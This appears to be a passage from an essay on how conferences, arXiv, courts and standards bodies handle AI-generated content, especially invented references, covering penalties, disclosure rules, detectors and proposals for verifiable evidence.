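The 2026 *Peer-review Ethics* rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibit fraudulent or "knowingly inaccurate" statements but don't mention non-existent references. An author who never noticed an invented reference could argue that the rule doesn't apply. ICML has been much stricter with authors when they act as reviewers. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers, who had to review in return for submitting, broke the AI rules they had agreed to. The organisers probably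 missed many others, since 22.5% of the respondents barred from using language models said in an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers that they had used one anyway (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

The penalty at arXiv is a year's suspension. Authors already had to take full responsibility for a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated", according to the announcement quoted by FlowingData (2026). AI Directory, citing 404 Media, reports that a moderator and a section chair must both confirm the problem, and that authors can appeal. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In a number of cases they must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts its restrictions. All co-authors normally share the responsibility, unless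 somebody listed them without their consent. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted it.

| Venue | Trigger | Who confirms it | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Reference to a non-existent work | Programme chairs and senior area chairs | Rejection, even after acceptance | None announced, but authors can resubmit |
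| ICLR 2026 | Reference to a non-existent work, or one with egregious errors | Area chairs, then programme chairs | Rejection | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Hallucinated reference | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Mostly AI-written text | Track chairs, using a detector | Rejection | For 123 of 301 papers |
| ICML 2026 | Fraudulent or knowingly inaccurate statement | Chairs or an oversight committee | Rejection or other sanctions | Not specified |
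| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | Moderator and section chair | One-year suspension | Yes |

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts support arXiv's rule but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. One likely reason is the volume, which Zhao and colleagues estimate at 3,353 non-existent references on arXiv in a single month. Two people have to confirm every case, and most affected papers contain only one or two such references. Sigurðsson says that tools exist but that they take a lot of effort to test and deploy and soon go out of date.

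### Courts and standards bodies

Courts held lawyers responsible for their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify also either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing, or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule later that year and dropped it in 2024.

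A second certificate probably adds little, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with the certificate. Courts benefit more from the opposing side's strong motive to look up every case, which makes invented ones likely to be caught. A judge can then impose a fine or order repayment, which the lawyer can appeal. Lawyers still file invented cases, perhaps because they believe the cases are real, in which case the threat of a penalty can't deter them.

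The standards bodies where the complaints began have so far produced advice without penalties. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) leaves the use of AI to personal choice but holds each contributor responsible for the result. It warns that automated arguments can cause "second-hand burdening" of other members. The board endorses the note, but W3C as a whole does not.

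*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) advises IETF participants to form a position before turning to AI, to check that the output still expresses it, and to be open about how they work. Readers who suspect AI use may ask the sender about it on the list, but not as an accusation. Farrell and Feng call these recommendations "extremely tentative". The recommendations cover only discussion, such as emails and slides, so they would not apply to the sample document. One participant suggested a code of conduct with bans for breaches, and another thought a ban on language models would never work. The draft also mentions a possible model, a practice direction on AI in court documents that the Irish courts issued in July 2026.

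### Evidence that is quicker to check

A penalty may persuade authors to check their work, but readers still can't see whether they did. Authors could help by supplying evidence that readers can confirm quickly. The table shows the estimated effect on the sample document, again using assumed times and assuming the author has read the sources.

| Evidence from the author | Author's extra minutes | Reviewer's minutes without it | Reviewer's minutes with it |
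|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable record of each of the 60 references | 60 | 120 | 10 |
| Quotation and page number for each of the 60 sourced claims | 180 | 900 | 300 |
| Automatic tests for the ten examples | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 1,220 | 410 |

The author spends less than six hours, which saves 13.5 hours for each reviewer who checks everything. That reviewer still needs 38 hours for the full check, including 30 on the claims without a source.

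Requiring authors to quote the passages they rely on would save reviewers the most time. An author who hasn't read the sources would need about 15 hours to find the quotations, but should have done that work anyway. Lawyers already provide quotations with page numbers. Models still invent quotations, but a reader with a page number can check one page instead of searching a whole judgment. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph of the source limits the finding, so the reviewer has to read past the quoted words.

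Many software projects automatically run tests on every proposed change before a person reviews it. Conferences ask for less. NeurIPS asks for submitted code to be self-contained and executable where possible, with an explanation if it isn't. ICLR encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require reviewers to look at it. The W3C board thinks language models are good at writing demos and tests when an expert uses them, so this kind of evidence is getting easier to supply. But if a model gets the example wrong, its test may contain the same mistake.

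Authors could also list the few claims on which their recommendation depends. The closest existing requirement is the checklist that NeurIPS requires with every paper, but it covers matters such as reproducibility and ethics, not particular claims. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, which makes it easier for authors to answer truthfully. An author could leave the weakest claim off a list of key claims, so to guard against this, a reviewer can add a few claims of their own.

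Draft labels take even less work. Every Internet-Draft carries a notice that it is a working document, is valid for at most six months, and should be cited only as work in progress. In Atlassian's experiment, a label and a request for feedback made readers more willing to criticise. A notice that appears on every document may not have the same effect, and readers can't use it to tell which drafts the authors have checked.

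### Spinellis's proposal

In August 2026 the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis proposed a way for software to check references. The agencies that register DOIs hold an official record of each work. Authors would embed a copy of that record in the PDF for every cited work with a DOI, and the venue's software would compare the copy with the original. The software would also compare the record with the visible reference, because a model could copy a correct record and still write a false reference on the page. It would then report how many references have no DOI and need a person to check them.

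The method would avoid many of the errors that existing checkers make when they read references from a PDF. It would help less with a standards proposal, which is likely to cite web pages, specifications and other drafts that have no DOI. Spinellis doesn't report a trial, and accepts that the method can't show whether a cited work supports the claim.

Spinellis also doubts that perfecting references is worthwhile. A long reference list used to show that an author knew the literature, but now anyone can generate one. He therefore proposes that venues ask for fewer references, keep only those that a claim needs, and stop giving authors extra pages for them. He points out that Einstein's first paper on special relativity has 31 pages and no references. Instead of writing the usual survey of related work, authors would archive an AI-assisted literature search with its queries, results and analysis.

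Citing fewer references would save reviewers only a little time. If 40 of the sample document's 60 references were there for show, removing them would save 80 minutes out of 52 hours. Removing a reference that a claim needs would make the review longer, because a claim without a source takes twice as long to check. The comparison with Einstein is also misleading, because his readers could follow the derivations on the page, while a claim that a format beats its rivals depends on outside facts about those rivals.

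An archived search is more promising because a reviewer can rerun it. Someone would still have to read the closest papers, since Zyskind found that language models often exaggerate how close earlier work comes to answering a question.

### Page limits, quotas and fees

ICLR and NeurIPS limit the main text of a submission to nine pages. Nine pages of the sample document would contain about 50 items and take about 12 hours to check. But the limit doesn't apply to references or appendices, and ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read the appendices. An author can therefore move doubtful material to an appendix instead of deleting it. The 53 papers in which GPTZero found probable hallucinations had also kept to a page limit.

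For its 2027 conference, ICLR has also limited each author to 20 papers, and the chairs will reject any excess at random. Authors on three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper needs a qualified author who will review at least three. These rules make authors who submit many papers do a larger share of the reviewing, though they don't make authors check their own work.

Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), IJCAI-ECAI, another AI conference, charged $100 for each 2026 submission with an author who was also on another paper. The money went to reviewers, partly through reduced registration fees. At the $69.25 an hour that Aczel and colleagues used, $100 pays for less than an hour and a half of a reviewer's time, while a full check of the sample document costs about $3,590. The fee may discourage people from submitting weak papers in bulk, but careful and careless authors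 pay the same, so it gives them no reason to check references. The organisers promised to assess the effects, but they announced the fee before there were any results.

### Disclosing AI use

Disclosure rules are common but vague. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computing conferences had a disclosure rule. They also analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. Of the papers accepted for EMNLP 2025, 40% had a statement, as did 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Most statements disclosed polishing or help with code, the uses that readers care less about. The 109 researchers they surveyed consistently expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors didn't do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones.

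ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires a section on AI use in every paper, and offers a template that includes the sentences "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work" and "We take responsibility for the final content of this work". Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 of the first papers under this rule, and most accepted responsibility. The template probably explains much of this. Authors will copy a sentence about checking, or can have a model write it, so including one doesn't show that they checked anything.

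None of the 160 papers reported using no AI, so readers learn almost nothing from being told only that the authors used it. A participant quoted in the IETF draft feared that people would dismiss disclosures without reading them, as they do cookie banners. Details of how authors used AI could still be useful, but ICLR recommends, but does not require, that authors disclose AI help with formatting references, which is one way false references get into a list.

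People may also lie. Levine (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, thought that people who submit the worst drafts would lie, either because their English is too poor to understand the rule or because their employer pays a bonus for published standards. Leysen and colleagues cite He and Bu (2026), who found that journal papers with statistical signs of AI use in early 2025 outnumbered those that disclosed it by about 40 to one.

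Authors who disclose AI use might therefore be at a disadvantage to those who say nothing. Leysen and colleagues tested this by changing only the AI-use statement in 150 ICLR submissions, which six AI reviewers then rated. Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step.

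Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference where one AI reviewer decides and only one paper discloses using such an agent. Where the penalty for disclosure was significant, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than a second review would have produced by chance. The penalty might matter less if every author who used an agent disclosed it, because papers compete for places. Each author therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope that others disclose.

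Evidence is mixed on how human readers respond when AI use is disclosed. Leysen and colleagues cite research showing that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, but in another study machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when they knew how people and AI had shared the writing. Leysen and colleagues found no study of whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

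The position-paper track at NeurIPS tried to reward honesty about AI use. If authors had declared no AI use, or had declared nothing, the track rejected their paper when the detector flagged at least 50% of the text. For other authors the threshold was at least 80%. Only 22 papers fell under the 50% threshold, and the rule is only as reliable as the detector. Authors who truthfully report using no AI are most at risk from a false alarm.

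### Honest mistakes and outsiders

A strict rule will sometimes punish a careful author. Jessica's friend, whose correct list gained an invented paper when a model reformatted it, could have lost a place at ACL 2026 for that one entry. Sakai and colleagues don't want conferences to penalise minor errors heavily, because authors may have copied them from other papers and because conferences, unlike some journals, don't correct references themselves. They would give authors the checking software before submission. The ACL chairs could reply that the check takes two hours and that authors had been told they had to do it. A venue could meet both concerns by running a checker when papers arrive, giving authors a few days to correct the list, and rejecting a paper only if false references remain. Some careless authors would substitute real papers they haven't read, so someone should also check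 that the corrected references support the claims they are cited for.

Joint responsibility is harder on people who wrote only part of a paper. A statistician who contributed one analysis may know nothing about the references in the introduction, but could still be barred from arXiv for a year because of them. But the statistician can run a free reference checker on the whole list in a few minutes, and the rule gives every co-author a reason to do so.

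Newcomers have fewer ways to recover from a penalty. An author with no record may find it hard to get three papers through peer review before returning to arXiv. ICLR's quota allows authors only one paper without a co-author who has published at a major venue, however good their work is. Its organisers say growth in submissions has made such limits necessary. The IJCAI-ECAI fee was less of a burden on newcomers, since a newcomer with a single paper paid nothing unless a co-author had submitted another.

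Some rules that seem neutral make extra work for second-language authors. ICLR requires authors to disclose help with translation, such as using a model to translate a paper from Turkish, but only recommends that they disclose using a model to draft parts of a paper in English. References with translated titles also produce false alarms that someone has to clear.

The NeurIPS chairs tested their detector on ten translated samples, and it flagged none. But a detector that flags a quarter of translated passages would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time. With such a detector, a paper whose author translated every page might score far higher than one with a few polished paragraphs. The test is reassuring, but too small to justify rejecting papers without appeal.

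### Judging the document alone

Gropper (2026) told the W3C list that it is "fundamentally unfair" to restrict the tools of someone who takes full responsibility for a post. On this view, a bad post should harm the sender's reputation equally whether or not a model wrote it, and the only problem is that nobody can enforce the responsibility. ACL and arXiv apply much the same principle to references. The ACL chairs rejected papers with non-existent references whether a person or a model had produced the references.

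Under this approach, a chair can confirm that a work doesn't exist without guessing how the reference got there, and authors have no reason to hide their methods. It also protects people like Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker. Feng decides what to say, has an AI assistant draft it in English, and checks that the draft expresses the intended position. Farrell and Feng wrote their IETF draft together after one such exchange on a mailing list, in which a reader recognised the AI's style and stopped engaging. As a reader, Farrell still thinks it rational to ignore messages that seem to come largely from AI, because nobody can tell whether the sender means what they say.

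The NeurIPS chairs make a similar case for asking who wrote a paper. They argue that authors may have verified every line of a model's output, but reviewers have only the authors' word for it. This argument is strongest for position papers, which consist mostly of reasoning that reviewers can't check with a registry or a test. It is much weaker when the author supplies quotations, records and working tests, because reviewers can then check the evidence without trusting the author.

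Cunningham expects that if models become better at refereeing than at writing, unknown authors will benefit, since readers who can easily check a paper don't need to know who wrote it. They also wouldn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote it. For now, many claims are still hard to check, and readers who can't check them will keep relying on what they know about the author.

Reputation works badly on an open mailing list. In the thread that Gropper was answering, Kyle Den Hartog pointed out that a spammer can escape a bad reputation by creating a new email address in seconds. Forums that make people earn the right to post can prevent this, but they also shut out newcomers who have something to say. Capell suggested an AI moderator that would let AI-written messages through if they showed evidence of human assessment. When Capell tried this on several messages, it blocked the ones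 Capell would have blocked. The test was small, and Capell was the only judge. A sender could also ask a model to add the evidence.
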